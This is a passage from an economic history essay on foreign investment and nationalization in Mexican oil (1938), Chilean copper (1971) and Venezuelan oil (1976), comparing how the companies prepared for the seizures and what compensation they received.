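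In the richest fields, the oil sat in limestone on top of pressurized salt water, which rose as the oil came out. According to Brown, Mexican Eagle's best well, Potrero No. 4, had yielded almost 105 million barrels in nine years when salt water appeared in December 1918. Late in 1920, three of the companies discussed slowing production to hold the water back. They could not agree on a policy, and each drilled more wells to replace the ones it was losing.

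American fields with many small leases had the same rush without any threat of nationalization, because neighbours could pump any oil that a company left in a shared pool. Haste alone therefore does not show that the owners in Mexico expected to lose their property.

Political fear may also have held back investment. The oil historian Daniel Yergin thought that companies could have overcome the salt water with more capital, better technology and new exploration, but that they were reluctant to spend the money during the revolution. The drilling record fits this view in one period, 1927 and 1928, when the number of exploratory wells fell to 570 and then 237 while the companies were fighting the petroleum law of 1925. But if the law had been the main obstacle, drilling should have picked up after the settlement of 1928. Instead it fell by more than half, to 114 wells in 1929, and never came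 near its old level. By then oil was cheap and other countries looked better, so the companies had reasons to stay away even if fear had first driven them off. Still, the timing suggests that the law was at most a secondary cause.

Taxes don't support the political explanation either. Maurer estimates that the tax burden on crude producers fell continuously after 1922. Taxes rose from 15 percent of the value of Mexican crude in 1925 to more than 30 percent in 1931, which resembles gradual expropriation, but most of the later revenue came from import duties and from taxes on petrol sold in Mexico.

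### The shift to Venezuela

Rubio, in *The Role of Mexico in the First World Oil Shortage*, objects that all this evidence comes from inside Mexico. Oil companies were looking for oil worldwide in the 1920s, so steady spending in one country could still mean they were losing interest in it. American exports of drilling equipment to all countries grew about sixfold in real terms between 1922 and 1930. Exports to Mexico fell by little more than a quarter, but Mexico's share of the total dropped from 33 percent to 9 percent in 1925 and below 4 percent in 1930.

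The falling share is good evidence that companies preferred to put new money elsewhere, but it doesn't show why. A company would make the same choice whether it feared the Mexican government or expected its Mexican wells to produce water instead of oil. The timing slightly favors the second explanation. Most of the fall in Mexico's share came between 1922 and 1925, after the Supreme Court's reassuring ruling and before the hostile law, in one of the calmer periods of the dispute. Over the same years, the share of new wells that struck oil fell from 60 percent to 37 percent.

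Rubio doubts that Mexico was running out of oil. A US government geologist estimated its reserves in 1920 at 4.5 billion barrels, and subtracting what companies pumped afterwards leaves about 3.5 billion in 1925, seven times the figure for Venezuela. But this calculation assumes that the 1920 estimate was right, and the geologist made it before the worst of the flooding. The drilling results of the next few years are better evidence of what companies could reach.

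Her figures on demand are more persuasive. The United States imported 125 million barrels of Mexican crude in 1921 and only 26 million in 1927. Mexico could still have met American refiners' demand for foreign oil, but that demand fell sharply after large discoveries in California and Oklahoma. Mexican sales to other countries held up better. Part of the apparent collapse of Mexican oil therefore came from the end of a shortage that had followed the First World War.

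Venezuela gained most from what came next. Shell had its Venezuelan concessions by 1912, five years before Article 27, because its president wanted oil close to each of its markets. In 1922 Shell struck a gusher near Lake Maracaibo, and the other large companies followed. Wells there were very productive and transport was cheap. The country also had a dictator firmly in control, a docile workforce and a petroleum law that suited the industry. Venezuelan oil delivered to refineries on the American east coast cost 20 cents a barrel less than Mexican oil in 1927 and 7 cents less in 1930. Venezuela overtook Mexico in oil production in 1928.

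In an earlier article on the shift (1985), which Rubio quotes, Brown concluded that Mexican oil had lost its competitiveness, "a loss reinforced but not caused by revolutionary nationalism". I think this is about right, because it gives politics a real but secondary role and fits the order of events. The companies mostly sent new money to Venezuela and left the old wells and pipelines in place.

Rubio holds that the companies left only when Mexico expropriated them. That is true of the industry as a whole, but some firms began leaving years earlier. Mexican Seaboard got 57 percent of its oil from Mexico in 1931 and 20 percent in 1937. Penn-Mex closed most of its operations in 1932, blaming its failing wells. Its parent company, South Penn, authorized Penn-Mex to pay dividends whether or not it had earned them. South Penn took its part of a special payment of $5.18 a share and days later sold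 its remaining stake in Penn-Mex to the American oil company Sinclair. An owner would have done the same whether it expected a seizure or had failing wells.

### Poza Rica

In 1930 Mexican Eagle found a large new field at Poza Rica, near the Gulf coast. The field was a difficult investment because its oil cost more to produce than the company's earlier oil, it needed new pipelines, and 41 percent of it lay under federal land. A company determined to leave Mexico could have chosen not to develop the field, but Mexican Eagle began production there in 1932. Its total assets, adjusted for inflation, doubled between 1929 and 1935, and its return on assets, which had fallen to zero in 1928, recovered to about 7 percent.

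In May 1937 the company accepted a 35 percent royalty on the good crude from the federal part of the field, and the agreement took effect that November, four months before the expropriation. As in Vernon's later account, the government bargained hard once the company had found the oil and paid for the pipelines. The company agreed because the field was worth having even on those terms.

Poza Rica is strong evidence that a good enough oilfield could still attract foreign money twenty years after Article 27. The threat of expropriation may still have deterred investment in poorer fields, which would leave little trace in any company's accounts. Mexican Eagle's assets fell by about a fifth between 1935 and 1937, as a labour dispute worsened, but the index does not distinguish money taken out of Mexico from ordinary wear on equipment.

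### The dispute of 1938

A labour dispute, rather than Article 27, brought on the final crisis. In November 1936 the national oil workers' union demanded $8.3 million in higher pay, along with long holidays, health insurance and control of hiring for all but 110 jobs in the industry. Cárdenas appointed a commission, which reported in August 1937 that the companies could afford $7.3 million. The labour board awarded that amount and gave the union more control over staffing, and the Supreme Court upheld the award in early March 1938.

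Whether the companies could pay depended on whose accounts were right. They reported combined profits of $3.7 million for 1936, while the government put the figure at $15.4 million and accused them of hiding profits by selling oil cheaply to their own affiliates abroad. Mexican Eagle accounted for most of the difference, reporting $3.9 million against the government's figure of $11.9 million. Maurer doubts that the American companies were hiding much, because Mexico had no corporate income tax and the United States taxed larger profits at 19 percent. But a company facing a wage claim and a nationalist public has reasons besides tax to understate its profits.

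The two sides were close on wages in the end. Early in 1938 the companies offered $6.5 million if they could keep complete control of staffing, but the union refused because it expected mass layoffs. The American companies were also concerned about other countries, since Bolivia had taken over Jersey Standard's concessions in March 1937 and yielding in Mexico might have encouraged unions in Venezuela. Their Mexican fields were old and mostly unprofitable, so they could risk losing them, while Mexican Eagle had much more to lose at Poza Rica.

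The most clearly recorded withdrawal before the decree was by Mexican Petroleum, which Jersey Standard had bought in 1932. After the court's ruling, the company closed 23 wells, moved oil from storage in the fields to the port of Tampico, probably for quick export, and shut a plant at Mata Redonda. It also told every employee in writing that it could not comply with the award. Mexican sources say the companies also emptied their local bank deposits and sent away tankers and foreign staff. These charges are plausible, but annual accounts can't confirm them because they don't show why or in which week a company moved its cash. At least some tankers were abroad when Mexico expropriated them, but this did not protect them, as a court in Alabama refused to stop the Mexican consul from taking possession.

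On 15 March the companies told the labour board that they could not comply, and the board suspended their labour contracts. Workers began seizing loading terminals and shutting down pipelines. Three days later Cárdenas announced the expropriation, saying that a paralysis of industry and transport would leave the country without basic supplies. Tampico and the pipelines mattered far more to Mexico than the companies' profits did, and by stopping work the companies had given the government an urgent reason to take over.

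### The boycott

After the decree, the companies tried to make the property useless to its new owner, the state company Pemex. Foreign technicians left, and by many accounts suppliers refused to sell Pemex spare parts or the lead additive it needed for petrol. Output fell from about 47 million barrels in 1937 to about 39 million in 1938, then rose to about 43 million in 1939. The companies had been training Mexicans for decades, and their former workers could evidently run the fields without them.

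Cutting Pemex off from its markets hurt more. According to *Mexican Expropriation of Foreign Oil, 1938*, a summary by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, Mexican oil exports fell by half and Nazi Germany became the main customer. Britain officially refused Mexican oil, though it had bought little before.

The companies then sued to claim Mexican cargoes as their stolen property. An American federal court dismissed a case over $1.7 million worth of oil because Mexico had sovereign immunity. Belgian and Dutch courts reached similar decisions. In France, Mexican Eagle won at first, lost on appeal, and had to pay damages to distributors who had waited ten months for their oil. Once buyers knew courts would not take the oil from them, American middlemen arranged barter deals with Germany and Italy. Meanwhile, demand inside Mexico was growing fast, and Pemex turned to its home market.

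The American government had a stronger weapon in the Treasury's purchases of Mexican silver. Silver supplied 24 percent of the Mexican government's revenue in 1936, twice as much as oil taxes. Historians disagree about how forcefully Washington used this weapon. In Maurer's account, Secretary of State Cordell Hull got the Treasury to suspend its purchases and cut the price it supported, then used hostile bills in Congress to keep up the pressure. According to the Office of the Historian, the American ambassador asked Mexico to treat Hull's note as undelivered, and Hull backed down because the Treasury opposed him. President Roosevelt did not want to push Mexico towards Germany, and once war began in Europe his government pressed the companies to settle.

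### What the companies got

Sinclair settled separately in 1940, accepting $8 million and the right to buy 20 million barrels at 25 cents a barrel below the market price, a discount worth another $5 million. The other American companies held out until Washington imposed terms. In April 1942, a committee of two engineers, one American and one Mexican, awarded them about $24 million, most of it to Jersey Standard, and Mexico eventually paid them about $30 million. Mexican Eagle settled in 1947 for $81.5 million, and with later payments it had received $132.8 million by 1962.

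The companies had demanded much more, partly because they claimed to own the oil still in the ground. The Mexican historian Lorenzo Meyer counted that oil and calculated that Mexican Eagle received only a third of its property's value. Maurer instead compares the payments with what investors had recently paid for the companies, after converting everything to 1938 dollars and allowing for the years of delay.

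| Company | Market value before the seizure | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican Petroleum | $19.2 million | $19.4 million |
| Mexican Eagle | $12.2 million | $43.6 million |

On this measure Jersey Standard broke even and Mexican Eagle did extremely well. But a share price before a seizure already reflects investors' fear of one. In 1936 Mexican Eagle's market value was about three times its yearly profit by the company's own figures, a low multiple for a company with a large new oilfield, Poza Rica. Investors expected either that the field would disappoint or that somebody would take it. If they expected a seizure, the market value is too low a standard for fair compensation, and Mexican Eagle's settlement was less generous than it looks.

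Mexico settled with Mexican Eagle more because it wanted American credit than because of the British boycott. After the war it sought American loans to expand Poza Rica, and at Britain's request Washington quietly withheld new ones until Mexico settled. By then Britain could not offer to end the boycott in return for better terms, because officials feared that Venezuela would retaliate against British companies there if Britain bought Mexican oil again.

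It is also unclear whether the American companies gained by holding out. Based on the government's estimates of 1936 profits, Sinclair's deal was worth more than twenty years' profit and Jersey Standard's about ten. These figures are rough, and the two companies had different assets. Mexico may also have paid Sinclair extra to break the companies' united front, in which case the others' refusal to settle raised the price Sinclair received.

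## Chilean copper, 1964 to 1971

The American companies Kennecott and Anaconda mined most of Chile's copper in the 1960s, and both lost their mines to the state in July 1971. Kennecott owned El Teniente, the world's largest underground copper mine. Anaconda owned Chuquicamata, the largest open pit, and the smaller El Salvador. They faced the same governments and mining laws but prepared very differently. Kennecott sold half its mine early and arranged for lenders, customers and the US government to lose money if Chile took the rest. Anaconda kept full ownership of its main mines until 1969 and invested much more of its own money. Theodore Moran, a political scientist who interviewed senior managers at both companies, drew the contrast in *Transnational Strategies of Protection and Defense by Multinational Corporations* (1973) and studied the industry at length in *Multinational Corporations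 and the Politics of Dependence* (1975).

Anaconda depended more on Chile than Kennecott did. In the mid-1960s El Teniente produced 30 percent of Kennecott's copper but only 13 percent of its earnings, because the company had large, cheap reserves in the United States. Chile supplied 51 percent of Anaconda's copper and 67 percent of its earnings. These figures come from *How Kennecott Succeeded in a Long-term Plan to Cut its Losses* (2011), an unsigned essay that closely follows Moran's account. Kennecott could plan for the possible loss of its Chilean business, so its strategy may owe as much to its lower dependence on Chile as to its foresight.

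Kennecott had also kept its spending low for decades. Between 1945 and 1965 it invested $53 million in El Teniente, little more than it needed to keep the mine running, while Anaconda invested $347 million in Chile. Low spending limited what Kennecott could lose, but it also antagonized Chileans. When Chile offered tax incentives in the mid-1950s, Kennecott's managers told the Chilean Congress that they still planned no substantial investment. According to Moran, this strengthened Chileans' determination to take over the mine once they had the skills to run it. Robert Haldeman, who ran Kennecott's Chilean business from the mid-1950s, thought nationalization was inevitable.

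### How Kennecott prepared

By the late 1950s Kennecott was struggling to maintain output at its El Teniente mine. It could either let production fall or pay for a large expansion in a country where it expected to lose the mine. It gained another option after Eduardo Frei, a Christian Democrat, won the presidency in 1964. Under Frei's policy of "Chileanization", the state would buy a share of each big mine and become the American owner's partner. Kennecott surprised Frei's negotiators by offering to sell a majority, and the state acquired 51 percent of El Teniente in 1967.

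Chile paid $80 million for the shares. Kennecott lent that money to the new joint company to help pay for the expansion, and contributed no other money. The rest of the funding came from the Export-Import Bank, a US government lender ($81 million), from Japanese and European lenders ($53 million) and from the Chilean government ($24 million), according to the CIA's *Chile* (1971), a secret memorandum written two months before the seizure.

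In exchange for its majority stake, Kennecott got a contract to manage the mine for at least ten years and a cut in its tax rate from over 80 percent to 44 percent. It had been keeping less than 20 cents of each dollar the mine earned. At the new rate the joint company kept 56 cents, of which Kennecott's 49 percent share was about 27 cents. The expansion would raise output by about 64 percent. If profit per ton stayed the same, Kennecott would then receive about 45 cents for every dollar the mine had earned before, more than double its old income, not counting interest on the new loans.

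Kennecott insured its loan, with interest, through a US government programme that the Overseas Private Investment Corporation (OPIC) later took over. The insurance exceeded the book value of the whole Chilean business before the deal, which was about $70 million. Book value is what a company's accounts show for its assets, usually their original cost less wear. The two sides also agreed to raise El Teniente's book value to about $285 million. Edwards (2025) reports in *Expropriation Without Compensation* that outside consultants had valued the mine at $244 million. A later government that paid book value for Kennecott's remaining 49 percent would owe the company about $140 million, twice the old book value of the whole business.

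Kennecott made the Chilean state guarantee, under New York law, both Kennecott's loan and the Export-Import Bank's. If Chile defaulted, Kennecott could sue over an unpaid debt without asking an American court to judge the nationalization. The oil companies had repeatedly failed to win back Mexican cargoes in court because they had no such contract.

Kennecott raised another $45 million from copper it had not yet mined. It signed long-term contracts with customers in Europe and Asia, then sold the right to collect their payments to European banks for $30 million and to a Japanese group led by Mitsui for $15 million. Both would get their money back only if El Teniente kept delivering copper. Haldeman said the aim was that nobody could expropriate Kennecott without upsetting "customers, creditors, and governments on three continents". Moran notes that this is an expensive way to raise money,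 because shifting the risk to banks and customers does not reduce it.

The plan relied on help from the US government, but Kennecott did not expect that help to be automatic. Its managers scorned companies that counted on the Hickenlooper amendment, a US law meant to cut off aid to governments that seized American property without paying. The US government had declined to apply the law formally when Peru took over an American oil company. Under Kennecott's plan, an insurance claim and an unpaid government loan would give two US agencies losses of their own to complain about.

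Kennecott also planned for a milder opponent than the one it got. While it was building these alliances, people in Santiago generally expected the next president to be a conservative or another Christian Democrat, who might yield to a little foreign pressure.

### Anaconda holds out

Anaconda sold the state 25 percent of Exótica, a new mine, but refused to sell any of Chuquicamata or El Salvador. That refusal became hard to sustain as the copper price rose from 31 cents a pound in 1964 to 47.5 cents in 1969, a gain Chile had to share with the companies. In June 1969, under threat of immediate expropriation, Anaconda agreed to sell 51 percent of both mines. TIME's *Chile* (1969) reported that Anaconda's shares fell to their lowest price of the year. Edwards puts the sale price at $197 million and the CIA at $175 million.

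Chile paid in government notes that it would redeem over several years, but by September 1970 it had redeemed only about $15 million of them. Both companies had sold 51 percent of their mines and were waiting for Chile to pay them back. The US government had insured Kennecott's loan in full, but it recognized only $22.5 million of Anaconda's insurance and disputed another $247 million. Anaconda had also paid for about half of a $300 million investment programme itself.

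Outside lenders do not explain the contrast as well as Moran's argument suggests. Anaconda had borrowed $145 million for its programme from the Export-Import Bank and from American and European banks, slightly more than the $134 million that outside lenders had put into El Teniente. If the prospect of angry creditors protects an owner, Anaconda should have been about as well protected as Kennecott. The clearest differences are Kennecott's insured loan and the smaller amount of new money it had at risk.

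Kennecott's generous tax terms did not last either. Frei's government added a surcharge on profits from high copper prices, and by the CIA's figures Chile's share of El Teniente's gross profits rose from 70 percent in 1967 to 83.5 percent in 1970. The 1970 share was higher than before Chileanization, and the increase came as the expansion neared completion, much as Vernon's theory would predict.

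### The amendment of July 1971

Salvador Allende, a socialist who had promised to nationalize the mines, won the election of September 1970 with 36.6 percent of the vote. Chile's constitution protected the agreements with the copper companies, and an ordinary law would have gone before a conservative Supreme Court. Allende therefore proposed to amend the constitution. The amendment cancelled the agreements and sent disputes to a special tribunal whose rulings nobody could appeal. Congress approved it unanimously on 11 July 1971. Even conservatives who wanted fairer terms voted for the takeover, so Kennecott could no longer expect much help from friendly politicians in Santiago.

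The foreign lenders had some influence. The CIA thought that Allende's government had probably drafted the amendment without realizing how large the lenders' loans were. Officials expressed surprise at the debts only in late February 1971. Allende then publicly promised to protect the lenders, though his promise did not cover the owners' shares. The CIA believed he moved slowly partly because of the conflict between taking the mines cheaply and keeping Chile's credit.

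The amendment based compensation on book value. The Comptroller General, an independent state auditor, would subtract any increase in book value since 1964, which cancelled Kennecott's revaluation. He would also subtract the value of ore in the ground and of equipment in poor condition. The president could then deduct "excess profits" going back to May 1955.

Allende set the limit for normal profits at about 12 percent of book value a year, though according to Elgueta's *El legado de Allende*, a defence of the nationalization, the decree set it at 10 percent. Edwards writes that Allende chose the higher figure at a working dinner in September 1971, hoping to placate the companies and the US government.

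Suppose a mine has a book value of $100 million and earns $20 million a year for fifteen years. The rule allows 12 percent of book value, or $12 million a year, and counts the other $8 million as excess, which totals $120 million. After this is deducted from the book value, the company owes the state $20 million. If the limit were 14 percent, the excess would be $90 million and the company would receive $10 million.

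The Comptroller's results for the three main mines, in millions of dollars, were as follows.

| Mine | Book value | Excess profits | Other deductions | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuquicamata | 242.0 | 300.0 | 18.5 | −76.5 |
| El Salvador | 68.4 | 64.0 | 6.0 | −1.6 |
| El Teniente | 318.8 | 410.0 | 219.2 | −310.4 |

The Comptroller awarded $10 million for Exótica and $18.3 million for Andina, two newer mines that had little or no past profit to deduct. Andina belonged mainly to a third American company, Cerro.

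Kennecott's lawyers objected that the $410 million of excess profits was more than all the income the company had received from El Teniente since 1955, which was $253.3 million. One reason, as the companies complained, is that the deduction included profits belonging to the state's own 51 percent share. Edwards found another reason in how Codelco, the state copper company, calculated profit rates. For the years after Chileanization, it divided El Teniente's profits by the mine's old book value, which gave a rate of 205.5 percent for 1969, compared with 77.5 percent on the revalued assets.

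The figures for Anaconda are also doubtful. Codelco calculated that the company earned an average of 22 percent a year in Chile from 1955 to 1959, but Anaconda's reports to the New York Stock Exchange imply 12.5 percent. If book value was constant and profits above 12 percent counted as excess in each year, using the reported figures would reduce the five-year excess by about three-quarters.

Edwards's broader objection is that the rule made no allowance for the risk of seizure, for which investors need a higher return. Kennecott earned 11.6 percent a year on its operations worldwide. If it faced a 10 percent yearly risk of seizure and expected half compensation, it would need about 17.5 percent in Chile to earn the same return on average. (Edwards gives 22 percent, but his formula yields 17.5.) The objection is sound, but it does not refute Chile's complaint about El Teniente, where Kennecott's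 profit rate averaged 32.3 percent even after Edwards's corrections.

Kennecott's rate of profit was high partly because the company had invested so little. The same profit is a larger percentage of a low book value, so more of it counted as excess under Chile's formula. A low book value also left less for the state to pay for. A company that had held back investment to limit its losses therefore received less compensation for both reasons.

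Edwards recalculated the compensation using a 14 percent limit, restored Kennecott's revaluation, and valued the mines closer to what a buyer might have paid. His total for the three mines is $85 million to $182 million. He argues that paying some compensation would have eased relations with Washington. It might have helped a little, but in September 1970, more than a year before the Comptroller announced his figures, President Nixon had already decided to try to keep Allende out of office.

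### Did the companies run the mines down?

Chile also accused the companies of skimming the richest ore and neglecting the mines. An owner who expects a seizure has reason to do both. But secure owners also tend to mine rich ore first, because money earned early is worth more. A fall in the ore's metal content would therefore not prove the charge.

The Comptroller's deductions suggest that the equipment was in fair condition. He subtracted $39.2 million for faulty installations at the three main mines, about 6 percent of their book value and a twentieth of the deduction for excess profits. Kennecott disputed even that amount. The government wanted to pay nothing, so it had every reason to make this deduction as large as its engineers could justify.

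More troubling evidence comes from the pit at Chuquicamata. The journalist Norman Gall, who visited the mine after the takeover, reported that its managers had brought in heavy machinery from Exótica to clear a large mass of waste rock from the ore. The waste had caused a major landslide about three years earlier, when Anaconda still ran the mine. Clearing waste is much like maintenance, because an owner who postpones it gets cheaper ore now and leaves the cost to the next owner. Anaconda may have postponed the work deliberately, but some of the backlog could have built up after the seizure.

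The Exótica mine also had serious trouble because its ore proved hard to process. Gall could not establish whether Anaconda had been negligent or had foreseen the problem. Anaconda owned 75 percent of the mine and would have borne most of the loss from a bad design, so sabotage is an unlikely explanation.

The investment figures are evidence against a general rundown of the mines in the last years before nationalization. About $150 million a year went into expanding the large mines from 1968 to 1970, and the programme was 90 to 95 percent complete when Allende took office. It was meant to raise the mines' yearly capacity from 590,000 short tons in 1966 to 970,000 in 1972. Kennecott had little reason to hold back investment at El Teniente, since most of the money came from others. The charge of neglect fits Kennecott's earlier record better, because El Teniente's capacity was only slightly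 higher in the mid-1960s than in the mid-1930s.

Anaconda's 1969 contract could have encouraged skimming later. Chile could buy the remaining 49 percent starting in 1973, at six to eight times yearly earnings, and Elgueta says the price would depend on profits in the two years before the purchase. Each extra $1 million of yearly profit in those two years would have added about $3 million to $4 million to the price. But those years would have been 1971 and 1972 at the earliest, so the clause cannot explain neglect before the takeover.

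### The engineers leave

Many Chileans expected the mines to run well without the Americans. The companies had trained Chilean engineers for decades, and only five of El Teniente's roughly 600 supervisors were American when Allende won the election. But according to Gall, the Chileans trained for a new smelting process there all left to work abroad, and some people said that Communist and Socialist union leaders had encouraged them to go. A new computer for controlling the process stood unused in the smelter.

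After the election, Chuquicamata lost nearly half of its 466 supervisors, and its respected production manager resigned in protest at the struggle for control among the governing parties. His superior, a Communist, told Gall that only 17 of the mine's 35 largest trucks were working. Drivers were crashing them and spare parts were short. Anaconda's New York office had done the mine's planning, research and equipment design, and had bought about $20 million of spare parts a year. Anaconda probably did this for convenience, but it kept much of the know-how outside Chile.

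Chile produced about 712,000 metric tons of copper in 1971, a third less than the companies had planned. Moran describes this as 13 percent above the companies' best year, 1969. But the CIA's figure for 1969 is equivalent to about 690,000 metric tons, which makes the increase only 3 percent, a poor result given so much new capacity. The takeover did not cause the whole shortfall. New facilities were just starting up, and the CIA had expected output at the large mines to be about 10 percent below plan even at best.

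The CIA also estimated what lower output would cost Chile between 1971 and 1976. If production went to plan, and Chile repaid the lenders and compensated the companies at book value over many years, nationalization would bring in about $600 million more in foreign currency than the existing agreements. If production stayed 20 percent below plan, Chile would be more than $600 million worse off than under those agreements. The shortfall would cost at least $1.2 billion, about four times what Chile would save in those years by refusing to compensate the companies. The prospect of losing the engineers could have deterred Chile's leaders much more than any claim for payment, but they did not foresee the departures in time.

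### What each company recovered

Allende's government paid neither Kennecott nor Anaconda for the 49 percent that Chile seized in 1971. In February 1972 Chile promised to pay Kennecott $84 million, roughly the amount of the insured loan, but that loan was the price of the 51 percent that Kennecott had sold in 1967. Moran counts the loan and its interest, at least $93 million, as compensation. He adds that Kennecott had received about $115 million in profits since 1964 from a business with an initial book value of $69 million. On this reckoning, Kennecott did well financially while Anaconda got nothing.

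Both companies went to court outside Chile, in cities including New York, Paris, Rotterdam and Stockholm. *Nacionalización y privatización del cobre chileno 1971-2002* (Nazer, 2003) reports that courts ordered the seizure of Chilean copper cargoes, and that these orders lasted until Allende fell. A US federal court also froze the Chilean government's bank accounts after Chile failed to pay notes from the Chileanization deals. Kennecott's case in France was harder than a debt claim because, to recover the commercial value of its shares, the company had to persuade the court to reject the excess-profits rule, the deduction for faulty equipment and Chile's claim to the ore in the ground.

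General Augusto Pinochet overthrew Allende in September 1973. The new military government wanted good relations with the United States, so it dropped the excess-profits deduction and settled with the companies in 1974, agreeing to pay mostly in instalments over about ten years.

| | Kennecott | Anaconda |
|---|---|---|
| Price agreed for 51 percent | $80 million, lent back | $175–197 million in notes |
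| Undisputed US insurance in 1971 | The whole loan | $22.5 million |
| Settlement in 1974 | $68 million | $253 million (Edwards) or $194 million (Nazer) |
| Company's claim | $276 million | $325 million |

Anaconda was still pursuing insurance claims for about $154 million, which OPIC had rejected in September 1972, according to *Examination of Financial Statements of the Overseas Private Investment Corporation* (1976), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. The dispute was partly about when the expropriation had taken place, since Anaconda had already sold 51 percent under threat in 1969. OPIC also had a strong motive to refuse, because in June 1973 it held $142.5 million in reserve against $394.2 million of possible claims, by GAO's count. Arbitrators ruled in Anaconda's favour in July 1975 but left the amount to later talks, and OPIC asked a federal court to set the ruling aside.

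Judged by the final payments, Kennecott's strategy had less of an advantage over Anaconda's than it seemed to have in 1972. Edwards's estimates of the mines' future income imply that Kennecott's remaining shares and its loan were together worth about $330 million to $420 million at the time of the seizure. Anaconda's shares in its two main mines and its unpaid notes were worth about $345 million to $425 million. Kennecott recovered about $161 million, if Chile or OPIC repaid the loan with interest. Anaconda recovered $194 million or $253 million, not counting insurance. If Anaconda's settlement covered the notes as well as the shares, it recovered at least as large a fraction of its property as Kennecott did, and probably a larger one.

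But that recovery depended on a coup Anaconda could not have counted on in 1969. Kennecott's insured loan was safe whoever governed Chile, and the company had put no new money into the mine. If Allende had stayed in power, Anaconda would have had little to rely on except seized cargoes and a disputed insurance policy.

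## Venezuelan oil, 1971 to 1976 and 2007

Venezuela nationalized its oil industry on 1 January 1976 and took control of the last privately run oilfields in 2007. Before the first takeover, the companies had decades of notice and no rights beyond the end of their concessions, and they cut exploration and drilling long before it happened. For the projects taken in 2007, they had signed 35-year contracts with compensation clauses and a right to take disputes to foreign arbitrators. They invested about $11 billion under these contracts and kept producing until the government demanded majority control.

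### A deadline in 1983

A 1943 petroleum law extended the companies' concessions for forty years. From 1983 the concessions would revert to the state, and the land and the equipment on it would pass to Venezuela without payment. The companies accepted higher taxes in exchange for the forty-year term, and the industry, which had already drawn investment away from Mexico, grew for another fifteen years. The largest producer was Creole, a subsidiary of Jersey Standard (later Exxon). Pratt writes in Kiddle's *Energy in the Americas* that Creole at times earned 40 percent of its parent company's worldwide profits.

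The expansion ended around 1958. A dictatorship had just fallen, and the government raised its share of oil profits from 50 to 65 percent by decree and announced that it would grant no more concessions. Çakır Melek (2014), in *Productivity, Nationalization, and the Role of "News"*, compiled fifty years of data on the industry. Capital spending fell by more than 70 percent between 1958 and 1961, while it held steady in the rest of the world, and it stayed low until 1975. From the early 1960s the companies pumped more oil each year than they added to reserves. Output rose until 1970, when it reached about 3.7 million barrels a day, then fell to about 2.3 million in 1975. The number of wells drilled fell by 53 percent between 1971 and 1975, while higher prices were increasing drilling in the United States.

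The companies also withdrew foreign staff, who fell from 12 percent of the workforce in 1957 to about 2 percent by the time of nationalization. Foreigners had held the most important technical and managerial posts, and more than 70 percent of those still there in 1970 had a university degree.

The timing is odd if the companies were only preparing for 1983. A well like the one in the earlier example costs 100 and brings in 30 a year, so at 5 percent interest it pays for itself after four years. A company with a deadline at the end of 1983 would therefore keep drilling such wells until 1979. Exploration takes longer to pay off, but in 1958 the companies still had twenty-five years left.

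One explanation is that the companies expected to lose the fields sooner. *Oil nationalisations as protracted affairs* dates the start of this change to 1958, based on the gap between the price of oil and the cost of extracting one more barrel. An owner whose rights end on a fixed date should leave nothing profitable in the ground by then, so the gap should shrink towards zero as the date approaches. The gap did shrink after 1958, but the fall in oil prices in those years would have narrowed it even for an owner with secure rights.

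Spending also fell for other reasons. The same companies had cheaper and better oil in the Middle East, and the ban on new concessions left them less land to explore, whatever they expected to happen to the land they had. Spending in Venezuela had also been unusually high in the late 1950s, so part of the fall was a return to normal. Drilling fell by half in the early 1970s while prices were rising, which is better evidence that the companies were running down their assets. But the government was taking about 90 percent of profits by then, which would have discouraged drilling even without a deadline.

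Çakır Melek also built a model in which companies learn years in advance that taxes will rise and their foreign staff will leave. The companies explore less, extract more and employ fewer people, and the model reproduces about 80 percent of the path of output per worker from 1961 to 1980. In the model, a takeover without warning causes the country a larger loss at first, because activity drops at once, but a smaller loss in the long run, so a government might regret giving long notice. The model assumes that the companies knew what was coming, so it isn't evidence that they did. Çakır Melek adds that faster extraction can look like looting to the host government, so fear of a takeover can help cause one.

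### The reversion law of 1971

In July 1971, twelve years before the oil concessions were due to expire, Venezuela passed a law to stop the companies from handing over worn-out fields. Under its first provision, the concession holders' plants and equipment would pass to the state along with the land, so a company could not keep a pumping station by arguing that the concession covered only the oil.

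The law also required the companies to keep these assets in working order. A company that left in 1983 would have nothing in the country for the state to take as a fine, so the companies had to pay into a guarantee fund during the concession, which the state could keep if they failed to perform. The Ministry of Mines and Hydrocarbons gained wide powers of supervision and had an office specifically for assets due to revert. Çakır Melek writes that from then on the ministry in effect managed the industry jointly with the companies.

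Under article 12 of the law, the ministry could also order a company to explore. Under article 15, it could take back uneconomic fields before the concession expired. The law also provided for the early return of land that companies had left idle.

A presidential commission reviewed the results in 1974, in a report reprinted in the Instituto de Derecho Público's *Régimen Jurídico de las Nacionalizaciones en Venezuela* (1981). The exploration orders had worked fairly well. Between 1972 and August 1974 the ministry ordered 5,921 kilometres of seismic survey, and the companies carried out 7,281. It also ordered 191 exploratory wells, of which the companies finished 150, and 99 of those found oil. Two-thirds is a very high success rate for exploration, which suggests that many of the wells were close to known fields. A company under orders to drill has good reason to choose the sites most likely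 to have oil, and officials may not object if they judge compliance by the number of wells.

The orders did not restore overall drilling. Companies drilled the 150 wells during the same years that the total number drilled fell by half. The ministry could make companies explore where it chose, but the companies still decided how much to spend on developing what they found.

The evidence on maintenance is thinner. The commission accused the companies of disinvestment and, in some cases, of dismantling equipment as reversion approached. It also gave reduced maintenance as one reason industry employment had fallen since 1960. But President Carlos Andrés Pérez had appointed the commission to prepare a takeover he had already announced, and the conclusions of its report list no dismantled plant. The report's figures for exhausted fields are also small. The fields and refineries that might count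 as uneconomic had a book value of 98 million bolívares (about $23 million), or 2 percent of the roughly 5 billion the state expected to inherit. Officials had evaluated three of these fields and found none that was clearly uneconomic.

The commission expected exhausted fields to become a serious problem only towards the end of the 1970s. Venezuela nationalized the industry before then, so nobody learned whether the guarantee fund and the inspectors could have kept it in good condition during its last few years under the companies. The commission thought it too risky to wait and find out, and argued that the companies' own conduct had made early nationalization necessary.

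### What the companies got in 1976

After the price rise of 1973, waiting until 1983 became expensive for the state. According to the chronology in the Venezuelan magazine SIC (1976), Congress approved the nationalization law in August 1975, and the companies' property passed to the state on 1 January 1976.

Venezuela paid the companies about $1 billion, about half of it to Creole. The companies said they had invested about $5 billion, but the law limited compensation to net book value. They had sixty days to accept the offer. As in Chile, a company that had stopped buying equipment had little book value left to compensate.

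Net book value was still more than the companies were due under the concessions. A company that bought a $10 million compressor in 1974 got most of its cost back in 1976, whereas in 1983 it would have got nothing. The companies lost seven more years of production, but the state was taking 90 percent of profits, so those years were worth less to them than one would expect from the output figures.

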